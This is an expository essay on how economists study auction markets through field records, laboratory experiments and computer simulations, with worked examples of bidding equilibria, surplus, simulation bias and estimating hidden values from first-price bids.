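# Field Data, Laboratory Experiments and Computer Simulation in the Study of Auction Markets, and Whether Designer-Given Trading Strategies Can Be Trusted

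## Auction markets, private values and three ways of studying them

An auction is a market in which explicit rules turn bids into trades and prices. People use auctions to sell fish, cut flowers, government bonds, radio frequencies and the advertising space beside search results (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, 2020). Most centralised financial exchanges use the double auction, in which both buyers and sellers make offers, according to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), a study of trading by large language models.

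Economists study these markets using records of real trading, laboratory sessions in which paid volunteers trade, and computer simulations in which programs trade with each other. In a simulation, the designer writes the rules by which the traders bid, and the result may depend on those rules. The central question in choosing between the methods is when conclusions drawn from such designer-given rules hold.

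### Bidding for a single object

A buyer's private value is the most that buyer would pay for a unit of the good, and only the buyer knows it. Private values are the simple case because bidders would learn nothing about what the good is worth to them from seeing one another's values. The oil under a lease, by contrast, is worth roughly the same to every company, but each company has only its own estimate of that worth and would revise it after seeing a rival's geological survey.

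Most auction theory is based on two sealed-bid forms. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each corresponds to a familiar open form. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it, so bidders face the same problem as in a first-price auction. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and with private values the outcome is the same as in a second-price auction.

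A strategy is a rule for what to bid, ask or accept, given what the trader knows. In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid one's value, however the rivals choose their bids. Suppose the object is worth 80 to a bidder. Bidding 70 instead changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 90 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90, and the bidder then wins but pays more than the object is worth to them.

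Choosing a bid is harder in a first-price auction. A bidder who bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so each trader has a reason to shade, which means bidding below one's value (or, for a seller, asking above one's cost) to get a better price. Shading more increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. The best amount of shading depends on what the other traders bid, and they are also deciding how much to shade.

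In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the economist William Vickrey (1961) solved a simple case by looking for equilibrium strategies, which are strategies such that no trader can gain by being the only one to change. In this case, n bidders care only about their expected money gain, and each independently draws a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, each bidder bids (n − 1)/n of their value.

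To see why, suppose all the rivals follow that rule. A bid of b beats one rival when the rival's value is below b × n/(n − 1), so the chance of beating a single rival is proportional to b, and the chance of beating all n − 1 is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value v therefore chooses b to maximize (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹. At the maximum, the gain from a slightly better chance of winning offsets the loss from a slightly higher price, which gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b. Solving for b gives b = v(n − 1)/n, the same rule the rivals follow. With two bidders and values of up to 100, a bidder with value 80 bids 40, wins four times in five and expects to gain 32. Bidding 30 or 50 would reduce the expected gain to 30.

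The equilibrium bid in that formula depends on n, the number of bidders. In equilibrium, two bidders each bid half their value, while five each bid four-fifths. If a programmer writes the two-bidder rule and then raises the number of bidders to five, the average sale price rises from about 33 to about 42. It would rise to about 67 if the bidders switched to the five-bidder equilibrium. Nothing in the output shows that the programmed rule is no longer an equilibrium, yet a bidder with value 80 in the five-bidder simulation could gain 30 for certain by bidding 50, compared with about 16 on average under the rule.

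### Bids on both sides

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. Each seller has a private cost, the least they would accept for a unit, which corresponds to a buyer's private value.

A call market collects bids and asks over a period and clears them all at once. The clearing rule ranks bids from highest to lowest and asks from lowest to highest, then matches them in that order as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the form used in most theoretical work, all matched traders trade at a single price.

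In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can trade at any time while the market is open. *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions* (Posada and López-Paredes, 2008) describes a typical version. There is one standing bid and one standing ask at a time, and a new bid must be higher than the standing bid, while a new ask must be lower than the standing ask. When a new bid reaches the standing ask, or a new ask comes down to the standing bid, the two parties trade at the price of the earlier order. For example, suppose the standing bid is 55 and the standing ask is 80. If a seller asks 70, that becomes the standing ask, and a buyer who then bids 72 gets the unit for 70. After the trade, the standing orders lapse and the process starts again with the remaining units.

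Exchanges and experimenters vary the details of auctions, including how the price is set. In *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency*, Asikis and Nax (2026) analysed laboratory data from markets with three different price rules. Under the first, the earlier order set the price. Under the second, a random draw set the price between the bid and the ask. Under the third, the buyer paid the bid, the seller received the ask, and the market maker kept the difference.

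### A market of eight traders

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, built a market small enough to work by hand and let language models trade in it. It has four buyers and four sellers, and each can trade one unit. Ranked as a call market would rank them if everyone bid truthfully, they look like this:

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
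| 2 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 85 | −35 |

The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the market's surplus is the sum over all trades made. The first three pairs add 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. A fourth trade would reduce the total by 35, so three trades are efficient and the maximum surplus is 120.

At a competitive equilibrium price, the number of units buyers want equals the number sellers want to sell. At 60, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers will sell, and at 75 there are three willing sellers but only two buyers. Any price from 65 to 70 is an equilibrium, with three units traded. The range starts at the third seller's cost, below which that seller withdraws, and ends at the third buyer's value, above which that buyer withdraws. In other markets, a trader who does not trade in equilibrium can set one end of the range. If the fourth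 buyer's value were 67 instead of 50, four buyers would want a unit at 66, so the range would start at 67.

Prices do not affect the total surplus. If the first buyer pays the first seller 40, the buyer gains 60 and the seller 10; at 90 the gains are 10 and 60, and the total is 70 either way. The total also does not depend on how the six traders who belong in the market are paired. If the buyer with value 100 buys from the seller with cost 65, the buyer with value 90 from the seller with cost 30, and the buyer with value 70 from the seller with cost 45, the total is 35 + 60 + 25, again 120. Surplus is lost when any of these six fails to trade or when someone outside the group takes their place.

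Suppose the buyer with value 50 trades first, buying from the seller with cost 30 at a price of 40. Both gain, and the rules allow the trade. The buyer with value 100 then buys from the seller with cost 45, and the buyer with value 90 buys from the seller with cost 65. Only the seller with cost 85 is left for the buyer with value 70, so they do not trade. The market has made three trades, the efficient number, but the surplus is 20 + 55 + 25 = 100. Allocative efficiency is the surplus realised divided by the largest surplus possible, here 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. The surplus is 20 below the maximum because a unit went to the buyer with value 50 instead of the buyer with value 70.

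If the seller with cost 85 also sells, to the buyer with value 100 at a price of 90, all eight traders can trade. The buyers with values 50, 100, 90 and 70 then buy from the sellers with costs 30, 85, 45 and 65 respectively. This produces more trades than in equilibrium but a smaller surplus, 85 out of a possible 120, or 70.8 per cent.

Shading causes the other kind of loss. Suppose the eight traders use a call market that sets its price halfway between the last matched bid and the last matched ask. If all are truthful, the price is 67.5 and the buyer with value 70 gains 2.5. By bidding 66, that buyer could lower the price to 65.5 and gain 4.5. The seller with cost 65 could likewise gain by asking 69. If only one of them shades, they still trade, at a better price for the one who shaded. If both do, the bid of 66 is below the ask of 69 and the two do not trade.

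The market has then lost a third of its volume and still scores 115/120, or 95.8 per cent, because the lost trade was worth only 5. Efficiency weights trades by their surplus, so failures near the margin barely lower it. It also does not depend on the prices at which trades occur, so a study that reports high efficiency has not shown that prices reached equilibrium.

### Environment, institution and behaviour

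In 1948 Edward Chamberlin described classroom markets he had run at Harvard. He dealt out cards with values and costs, and the students walked about the room and bargained in pairs. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) relates that trades outnumbered the equilibrium prediction in most of the 46 sessions, and that Chamberlin judged competitive theory inadequate for such markets. Vernon Smith, who had taken part as a student, kept the cards but had traders call their bids and asks to the whole room, and reopened the market for several "days" with the same values. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported that prices now tended towards equilibrium. The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989) offered $10,000 in prizes for a contest between trading programs, which the institute, a research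 centre in New Mexico, held in 1990. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) explains that they wanted to learn whether the auction's rules alone could account for the laboratory results.

Smith had changed the rules of Chamberlin's market but kept its values and costs in the same form, and he later built a general vocabulary on that separation. In *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) defines the environment as the collection of values that define the gains from trade. The institution is the language and rules of the market, which specify which messages traders may send, who sees them, and when they become a binding contract. Behaviour is the messages that traders choose, given the environment and the institution. In the market of eight,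 the environment is the eight numbers, the institution is the call market or the continuous double auction, and behaviour covers everything from truthful bidding to the shading that prevented the third trade.

The three methods differ in what the researcher knows about each part:

| Method | Environment | Institution | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field records | Hidden; the researcher infers it by assuming a strategy | Observed, in the exchange's rules | Bids, asks and prices observed; the strategy behind them assumed |
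| Laboratory | Set by the researcher | Set by the researcher | Observed |
| Simulation | Set by the researcher | Set by the researcher | Assumed, or produced inside the model by an assumed process of choice or learning |

Field records usually don't include traders' private values. Somebody who sees a bid of 66, an ask of 69 and no trade cannot tell whether five units of surplus were lost or whether the two traders had nothing to gain from each other. Asikis and Nax point out that economists need these values to judge most of what interests them about a market, including its efficiency and fairness. Economists can infer values from bids, a method called structural estimation, but they have to assume a bidding strategy, and the estimates are only as good as that assumption. For example, a bid of 40 in a first-price auction implies a value of 80 if the bidder plays Vickrey's equilibrium against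 one rival, 50 if the bidder plays it against four, and 40 if the bidder is simply truthful.

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter controls the environment and the institution and observes behaviour, as Smith (2007) describes in *Economics in the Laboratory*. The experimenter controls the environment with money, by assigning a subject an induced value, say 70, and paying the difference between 70 and the price of whatever the subject buys. This assumes that the payment is large enough for the subject to care about it more than about boredom or looking clever. The experimenter also sees what people bid but not the rule that led them to it, which Posada and López-Paredes give as a reason for turning to simulation.

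In a simulation the researcher can look up everything, the traders' strategies included, because the researcher put it there.

### Where the strategies come from

An exogenous strategy is one that the designer of a simulation fixes in advance and that stays the same even when the market changes. "Bid half your value" was exogenous in the example with two and then five bidders. An endogenous strategy is one that the simulated traders select, learn or evolve inside the model, so it can respond when the rules or the number of rivals change. Posada and López-Paredes observed in 2008 that in simulations of the continuous double auction, the modeller had usually chosen the traders' strategies. In their own model, each trader picks one of three published strategies based on past results. That choice is endogenous, but the three strategies and the method of choosing are still exogenous, so making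 strategies endogenous does not remove the designer's assumptions.

A designer can safely use an exogenous strategy in some auctions. In a second-price auction with private values, for example, bidding one's value is the best strategy whether there are two bidders or fifty. But leaving a strategy unchanged in a first-price auction produced a price of 42, where equilibrium bidding gives 67. The harm a fixed strategy does depends on how much the best strategy shifts when the market changes, and predicting that shift requires a theory of the best strategy.

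There is no accepted model of optimal trading in the continuous double auction. The Santa Fe Institute gave this as one reason for its tournament, saying that the game's complexity had so far prevented formal analysis. Smith wrote in 2002 that formal game theory may be unable to model markets of this kind, although ordinary people trade in them successfully. In April 2026 Asikis and Nax still found no established model of strategically optimal behaviour, and trained statistical models on laboratory data instead.

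The market of eight shows where the difficulty comes from. Early in the period, the buyer with value 100 sees a standing ask of 75. Accepting it yields a gain of 25. If the buyer waits, the price might fall to 68, for a gain of 32, or the buyer might not trade and gain nothing. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting has the higher expected gain when the chance of getting 68 is above 25/32, about 78 per cent. That chance depends on whether the buyer with value 90 takes the ask first, how soon the sellers lower their asks, and how much time is left, and the other traders are weighing the same questions about this buyer. Every trade also removes two people and so changes supply and demand for those who remain, as Smith noted in 1962. A trader here therefore needs a plan for every course the trading might take, whereas a first-price bidder needs only one number for each possible value.

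Auctions that clear at one moment are better understood in theory. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026), a study of price adjustment, cites two decades of theoretical work on their good incentives and efficiency. The newest result on how prices reach equilibrium also concerns such auctions. In *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, Pennanen (2026) studies a series of them in which all traders bid exactly what a trade is worth to them given what they already hold. He proves that holdings and prices stay within bounds, and that any combination they keep returning to is a competitive equilibrium, though for a distribution of wealth that the trading may have changed.

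This proof is a real advance, since experimenters had documented the phenomenon for sixty years without agreeing on an explanation. However, it assumes truthful bids. Pennanen defends the assumption as a way to isolate the effect of the market mechanism, adding that the incentive to shade bids fades as the number of traders grows and that studies of strategic trading suggest it slows convergence without preventing it. With eight traders the incentive is still present, and the proof does not cover trading in continuous time. In existing models of continuous trading, convergence depends on a particular assumption about how traders choose their bids, which is the point in doubt.

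The missing theory causes a different problem for each method. An analyst of exchange records has no agreed formula for inferring traders' values from their bids. An experimenter can still measure how well people do, but has no optimal strategy to compare them with. A researcher running a simulation can compare an outcome with the equilibrium range of 65 to 70 and the maximum surplus of 120, but has no standard strategy to program. If the simulated price settles at 60, the cause may be the auction's rules or the strategies chosen for the traders, and one run with one set of strategies is not enough to separate the two.

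## Comparing the methods on cost, repetition, control and realism

Researchers studying an auction market start with a claim, which determines what they must observe. Listing those observations before choosing a method helps, because the list often rules out a method.

To test whether a particular market, such as a port's fish auction, wastes surplus, a researcher needs a record of who traded and the values and costs of everyone who came to trade, including those who left without trading. The researcher doesn't need to know the traders' strategies. The figure of 83.3 per cent for the market of eight came from eight values and costs and a list of trades. The port's records cover the right traders but leave out their values. A laboratory copy of the auction has values, but the experimenter chose them, so the copy may waste more or less than the port does. The researcher therefore has to infer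 the values from the bids in the port's records.

To test whether people overbid under some auction rule, a researcher needs their values, their bids and a benchmark for what they should have bid. The benchmark is the bidder's value under a second-price rule and the equilibrium bid under a first-price rule, so in the first-price case the researcher also needs the number of rivals. A simulation with programmed bids cannot test for overbidding, because the programmer chose the bids. When no theoretical benchmark exists, a computer can still provide one by searching for the most profitable response to the bids people made in the laboratory.

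To show that one rule beats another, a researcher needs outcomes under both rules from similar traders with similar values, after the traders have had time to adjust to each rule. Prices are enough to compare revenue, but comparing efficiency also requires the traders' values. Field records seldom contain a clean comparison. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) points out that nobody can observe the same market both with and without an order for a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on 22 October 2018. The paper's market simulator can rerun the same day both ways. It also gives each simulated trader a separate stream of random numbers, so that changing one trader does not change the random numbers the others draw. But the traders adjust to a new rule only if the designer has built in a way for them to do so.

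Byrd and colleagues started from the economist Daniel Friedman's comparison of the same three methods. Friedman complained that laboratories are small and expensive, and that in simulations the traders' strategies "must be specified exogenously".

### What an observation costs

Experimenters pay people for their time. Grossklags (2007), in *Experimental Economics and Experimental Computer Science*, advises them to consider what subjects could earn elsewhere in that time, and to keep the flat show-up fee from outweighing the pay that depends on subjects' decisions. According to Duffy, a trading period in Gode and Sunder's comparison of people with random programs lasted four minutes for the people and 30 seconds for the programs.

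Suppose a market has twelve traders, each paid $20 an hour. A four-minute period then costs $16. A two-hour session costs $480 and, with half an hour of instructions, has room for about 22 periods. The periods are not independent, because the same twelve people learn from one another throughout, so a cautious analyst counts the whole session as one observation costing $480. Longer sessions would spread the cost, but Duffy notes that experimenters have to worry about boredom.

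Simulated sessions are far cheaper. Snashall and Cliff ran more than a million for *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) and estimated that running them on commercial cloud computers would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, or a few hundredths of a cent per session. An earlier study by Cliff used more than 3.4 million sessions. Wah, Wright and Wellman ran at least 62,500 simulations for each equilibrium they evaluated in *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (2017).

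Simulating a given set of strategies takes little computing. Finding out which strategies the traders would choose takes much more, because each combination needs its own runs. With 25 traders and 13 strategies there are about 1.9 billion combinations, and Wah and colleagues wanted at least 20,000 runs for each one they examined, so they had to approximate the market by a game with fewer players. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) used at least a million runs per combination, and the analysis took tens of processor-years spread over about six months.

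With field records, the traders put up their own money and the researcher pays only for access to the data, but a trading day cannot be repeated. Field experiments, in which researchers change something in a real setting, allow some of the comparisons that field records do not. Gneezy and Imas, who favour taking laboratory tasks to people in the field, warn that researchers give up control in field experiments, and that these are harder to repeat because each depends on its situation.

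| | Field records | Laboratory with people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per observation | Price of access to the data | In the example above, $16 per period or $480 per independent session | A few hundredths of a cent per session for Snashall and Cliff; much more in total when many strategy combinations need runs |
| Number of repetitions | None of the same day, though similar days may be plentiful | About 22 periods in a two-hour session | At least 62,500 runs per equilibrium for Wah and colleagues; more than 3.4 million sessions in Cliff's earlier study |
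| Control of values | None | High, through induced values | Complete |
| Control of strategies | None | Indirect, through instructions, information and practice | Complete, so any mistake in them is the designer's |
| Realism of stakes and traders | Actual traders with their own money | Real people, mostly students, usually playing for small sums | Low, unless the real traders are also programs |
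| Range of conditions | Whatever has occurred | A few per study, including rules that no exchange has tried | Very wide; 30 market environments for Wah and colleagues |

### Precise answers that are wrong

Repeating a simulation reduces sampling error, the error due to chance differences between runs. If single runs vary with standard deviation s, the average of N independent runs has a standard error of s/√N, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore halves the width of the interval. If the strategies are wrong, however, the average converges to a value that differs from the true one by some bias b. The expected squared error is b² + s²/N, and only the second term shrinks as N grows.

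Suppose a researcher asks whether a first-price or a second-price rule raises more revenue. Two simulated bidders draw values of up to 100 and use Vickrey's strategy for first-price auctions, bidding half their value. The winner pays half the higher value, on average 33.3. The researcher then switches to the second-price rule without changing the bidders' strategy. The winner now pays half the lower value, on average 16.7, so the first-price rule seems to raise twice as much.

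With 100 simulated pairs of values, the estimated advantage of 16.7 has a confidence interval of about ±2.3. With 62,500 pairs, the interval narrows to roughly 16.6 to 16.8. But bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid their full value. If they did, the winner would pay the lower value, which averages 33.3, and the two rules would raise the same revenue on average. The true advantage is therefore zero, and more runs of the same simulation would not move the estimate towards it.

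If a study used only 100 pairs of values but its bidders played the equilibrium under each rule, the interval would extend about 4 either side of the estimate. That is more than forty times as wide as the interval from 62,500 runs, but it would include the right answer in about 19 such studies out of 20. A small laboratory study can therefore be more useful than a huge simulation when the doubt is about behaviour, provided that the subjects do adjust their bidding to the rule.

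Extra computing time is more useful for varying a simulation's assumptions than for repeating the same trials. For over a decade, researchers regarded a trading program called Adaptive-Aggressive as the best in the published literature, based on fewer than 30,000 trials. Snashall and Cliff returned to the original test conditions and found that GDX, which IBM researchers had published in 2002, consistently outperformed it. They attribute the earlier mistake to too few trials, but their extra sessions also covered every mix of competing programs, and the winner depended on the mix. A million repeats of a mix that suited Adaptive-Aggressive would have made its lead look more certain.

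Some assumptions are built into the simulator. If it ignores the time a program takes to compute its next order, an elaborate program trades as quickly as a crude one. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) reported that the ranking of trading programs changed in a simulator that runs them in parallel. *Methods Matter* (2020) tested 15 pairs of programs in 19 ratios, dividing 1,140,000 sessions equally between one simulator of each kind. It found that a trader with no intelligence routinely beat ones built with AI techniques. A researcher who had run all the sessions on one simulator could not have seen how the choice of simulator affected the results.

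Repetition by other researchers is a separate matter. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, set out how much it adds. Let π be the share of tested effects that are real, α the chance that a study reports an effect where there is none, and p the chance that it detects a real one. The probability that a reported effect is real is then

pπ / (pπ + α(1 − π)).

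If one tested effect in ten is real, the significance level is 5 per cent and statistical power is 80 per cent, a significant result has a 64 per cent chance of reflecting a real effect. A second, independent success raises that chance to 97 per cent, taking 64 per cent as the new prior. Laboratory experiments are easy to repeat because experimenters publish their instructions and any university can recruit students. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, reran 18 published studies and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11.

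The formula allows only for chance. If both experiments used the same misleading instructions, both could succeed for the same bad reason.

Simulations should be even easier to repeat, since the same code with the same random seed gives the same output. Rebuilding one from its published description is harder. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) tried to rebuild the simulated market of Wah and colleagues, who reported 25 to 100 runs per sampled combination but not the number used in each experiment. The replication used 25 runs for each of 25,000 combinations, then resampled the results to match the original's smaller sample.

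### Control against realism

Smith wrote in 1982, in a passage that Duffy quotes, that control and measurement are much more precise in the laboratory than in field experiments or government statistics. Few economists dispute this, but there is disagreement about whether precise measurements of students apply to other people.

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) named five influences on behaviour, besides money calculations, that may differ outside the laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, how participants are selected, and the size of the stakes. In their model, a person judges an action by the sum of its effect on wealth and its moral cost or benefit. Scrutiny and social norms affect the moral part. When a choice has no moral side, the model reduces to maximising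 wealth.

Their evidence comes mostly from games about generosity. In one experiment they cite, 46 per cent of subjects who could share $10 with a stranger gave at least $3, but only 16 per cent did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. In another, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 per cent of the total. List also found that sports-card dealers rewarded a good price with good quality much less at a card show, when they did not know anyone was studying them, than in the laboratory.

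If the model is right, scrutiny should matter less in auction experiments, because few people think it immoral to bid low for an imaginary good. The concerns about stakes, context and selection still apply. Levitt and List add that laboratory subjects have less experience of the task and cannot ask friends or experts for advice. Both differences could matter in a market where professionals bid every day.

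The selection effect can be large. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Slonim and colleagues that invited 892 economics students to an experiment. Those who came had less money and more free time than those who did not, were more interested in economics and volunteered more often, and the imbalance on such measures could exceed two to one. The study also predicted that experiments with uncertain pay would attract people less averse to risk. This would directly affect bids in a first-price auction, because risk-averse bidders shade their bids less to make winning more likely.

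There is less evidence that using students is itself the problem. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) cites a review of 13 studies in which students and professionals played standard laboratory games. The professionals came closer than the students to what economic theory predicts in only one of the studies. Grossklags mentions an experiment in which experienced financial traders earned less than students. But these comparisons took place in laboratories, so the professionals, like the students, had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching.

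Kessler and Vesterlund summarise two replies that Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, made to Levitt and List. First, an experimenter who worries about stakes, context or subjects can change them, and Camerer saw no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to predict it. Second, he argued that a study meant to guide a policy has to carry over to the place where the policy will apply, but that generalising to the field is beside the point for a study meant to uncover general principles, because its findings are not meant to describe any particular place.

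The practical argument is the better of the two, although Al-Ubaydli and List found a gap in it. Laboratory subjects have agreed to take part and know they are in an experiment, and neither higher pay nor a more realistic task changes that. Camerer had conceded the point about observation. For selection, he proposed remedies such as larger show-up fees, which Al-Ubaydli and List expected to fail in many settings. On the argument about purpose, Kessler and Vesterlund reply that a principle is general only if it holds somewhere outside the laboratory where it was found.

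Kessler and Vesterlund propose separating the direction of an effect from its size. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a factor X and on many background conditions. For the size of X's effect to carry over from the laboratory, the effect must be linear and independent of the background conditions. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to move one way as X rises, and the change in background must not reverse that direction. Their example is the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction for, say, an oil lease tends to be the bidder who overestimated its value most, and so may pay too much. In laboratory auctions with students, the seller's revenue rose with more bidders and fell with public information about the lease's value. Oil executives may make the mistake to a different degree, but Kessler and Vesterlund expect both effects to have the same sign. Levitt and List themselves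 accepted that laboratory findings about direction are likely to generalise.

This settles much of the disagreement, but it helps less with the claim that one rule outperforms another. In the two-bidder example, the winner of a second-price auction pays 33.3 on average if both bidders bid their full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays an average of 40 if both bid 60 per cent of their value, and 26.7 if both bid 40 per cent. A modest difference in shading therefore reverses the ranking, and experience, stakes and attitudes to risk could all change how much bidders shade. Experimenters comparing two rules should report how far behaviour would have to shift to reverse the ranking, and the same calculation is useful for simulations.

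### Whether a model can surprise its maker

Mary Morgan (2005) argued in *Experiments versus Models* that an experiment on real people offers something that no model could, however realistic. A model can surprise the economist who built it, because nobody foresees everything that follows from a set of assumptions, but its results were still contained in those assumptions. People in a laboratory can go further and confound the economist by behaving in a way that existing theory cannot explain.

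The movement of prices towards equilibrium in Smith's 1962 markets was a surprise in Morgan's stronger sense. A programmer at the time would have needed a bidding rule to simulate such a market, and nobody knew what rule the traders followed. The defeat of the Adaptive-Aggressive program was a surprise only in the weaker sense, because it followed from the published code, although somebody had to run enough combinations to find it.

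In *Models, Simulations, and Experiments*, Francesco Guala (2002) explained the difference by how each method resembles the world. A good experiment involves the same kinds of causes as the world outside the laboratory, since people in both want money and learn from what happens to them. A simulation resembles the world only in form, in that its equations or rules produce similar patterns. Guala did not think that shared causes made it safe to apply laboratory results elsewhere. By Guala's definition, which Kessler and Vesterlund quote, an experimental finding is externally valid if the same cause produces the same effect in other circumstances of interest. Sharing the same kind of cause makes this plausible, but it still has to be shown.

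Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does Matter Really Matter?*, replied that running a simulation is itself an experiment on a physical thing, a programmed computer. She argued that conclusions about the world are justified when the system studied is similar to its target in the respects relevant to the question, which may be formal rather than material. For example, a meteorologist can forecast tomorrow's weather better with a computer model than with a tank of air and water, although the tank contains the same materials as the atmosphere.

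For the claim that people overbid, Guala's point and Parker's lead to the same choice, because the similarity that matters is being a person. They can lead to different choices in modern financial markets. Snashall and Cliff describe how programs have replaced most of the human traders in these markets, and how a single program at a large bank may handle orders worth $20 billion a day. A student in a laboratory may therefore resemble a trader in these markets less than a program does. But banks keep their programs secret, so a researcher who simulates such a market has to use published strategies and cannot easily check how closely they resemble the real ones.

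## Working from field data when traders' values are hidden

Auction houses and exchanges usually keep careful records, which often show every bid and ask, when it arrived, and which orders led to trades and at what price. Some exchanges also store the messages from failed orders, and economists have used these to study races between fast traders. Besides traders' private values, the records may leave out how many people came to trade, who arrived late or left early, and whether buyers outnumbered sellers, as Asikis and Nax note.

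Without the values, nobody can compute efficiency. Suppose a record covers two buyers and two sellers, each with one unit to trade. Buyer A bought from seller C, and the other two went home without trading. Here are the orders on record, with two sets of values and costs that could lie behind them:

| Trader | Order on record | Value or cost, first case | Value or cost, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
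| Buyer A | Bid 66, traded | 70 | 70 |
| Buyer B | Bid 60, did not trade | 62 | 90 |
| Seller C | Asked 55, traded | 50 | 50 |
| Seller D | Asked 69, did not trade | 68 | 65 |

In both cases the buyers bid less than their values and the sellers asked more than their costs, and the trade between A and C produced a surplus of 20. In the first case no other trade was worth making, so efficiency was 100 per cent. In the second case both buyers should have bought, for a total surplus of 90 + 70 − 50 − 65 = 45, so efficiency was 44 per cent. If buyer B's value had been 1,000, efficiency would have been about 2 per cent. The same record is therefore consistent with almost any efficiency.

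A buyer with a value of 90 probably would not have stopped bidding at 60, but that is an assumption about the buyer's strategy. Structural estimation always needs such an assumption, though methods differ in how much they assume and in whether anyone has tested the assumption.

### Recovering values from first-price bids

First-price auctions are the easiest place to start, because theory provides an equilibrium strategy. Vickrey derived the bids from the values. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) reverses this derivation to recover the values from the bids.

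Let G(b) be the share of bids at or below b, and let g(b) be the density of bids at b, which measures how thickly they cluster there. A bidder with value v who bids b beats one rival with probability G(b). With n bidders in all, the chance of beating the other n − 1 is G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Raising the bid by a tiny amount has two effects. The bidder pays that much more whenever they win, which happens with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. They also win slightly more often: the chance rises at the rate (n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b), and each extra win is worth v − b. At the best bid the two effects cancel, so (v − b)(n − 1)g(b) = G(b), and therefore

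v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b)).

An analyst can estimate every term on the right side of the formula from a sample of similar auctions. Counting bids gives G, and smoothing the counts gives g. The analyst then puts each bid into the formula to estimate the bidder's value, and these estimates together give the distribution of values. Guerre and colleagues proved that bids and the number of bidders determine this distribution, without any assumption about its shape. They did assume that each bidder draws a private value independently and that everyone plays the equilibrium.

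If three bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, in equilibrium they bid two-thirds of their values, so bids are spread evenly from 0 to 66.7. Then G(b) = b/66.7 and g(b) = 1/66.7, so G(b)/g(b) = b. The formula becomes v = b + b/2, or 1.5 times the bid. A bid of 40 gives a value of 60, which is correct because two-thirds of 60 is 40.

Now suppose the bidders really bid 80 per cent of their values. Bids are spread evenly from 0 to 80, the ratio G(b)/g(b) is still b, and the formula still returns 1.5 times the bid. But a bidder with value 50 now bids 40, and the formula gives 60. Every value comes out 20 per cent too high. The error in the bidder's profit is larger. A winner who paid 40 gained 10, but the analyst reports 20. Data from more auctions would not help, because three equilibrium bidders with values of up to 120 would produce the same distribution of bids.

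How much this matters depends on how the estimates are used. The bidder with the highest value wins in either case, so the analyst would still be right to conclude that the auction was efficient. The error matters more to a seller choosing a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. If the seller has no use for the object and values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the reserve that earns the most is half that maximum, so the analyst would recommend 60 instead of 50. In a second-price auction with these three bidders bidding truthfully, the higher reserve would leave the object unsold 22 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent, but average revenue would fall only from 53.1 to 52.2.

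Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders can expose the mistake. If five bidders also bid 80 per cent of their values, the formula multiplies each bid by 1.25 and correctly gives values of up to 100, because 80 per cent is the equilibrium for five. For the three-bidder auctions, the estimates reach 120. An analyst who knew that the goods were alike would see that something was wrong. In the field, though, better goods may attract more bidders, so estimated values can differ between small and large auctions even without this mistake.

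An analyst who spots the problem still has to decide what to assume instead. Bidding 80 per cent of value is the equilibrium for three risk-averse bidders whose utility is the square root of their gain. For them the correct formula adds half as much to each bid as the risk-neutral formula does, giving v = 1.25b. The same bids therefore imply values of up to 120 if the bidders are risk-neutral and up to 100 if they are risk-averse in this way. *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* notes that the few simple predictions theory makes about risk aversion are hard to test on field data.

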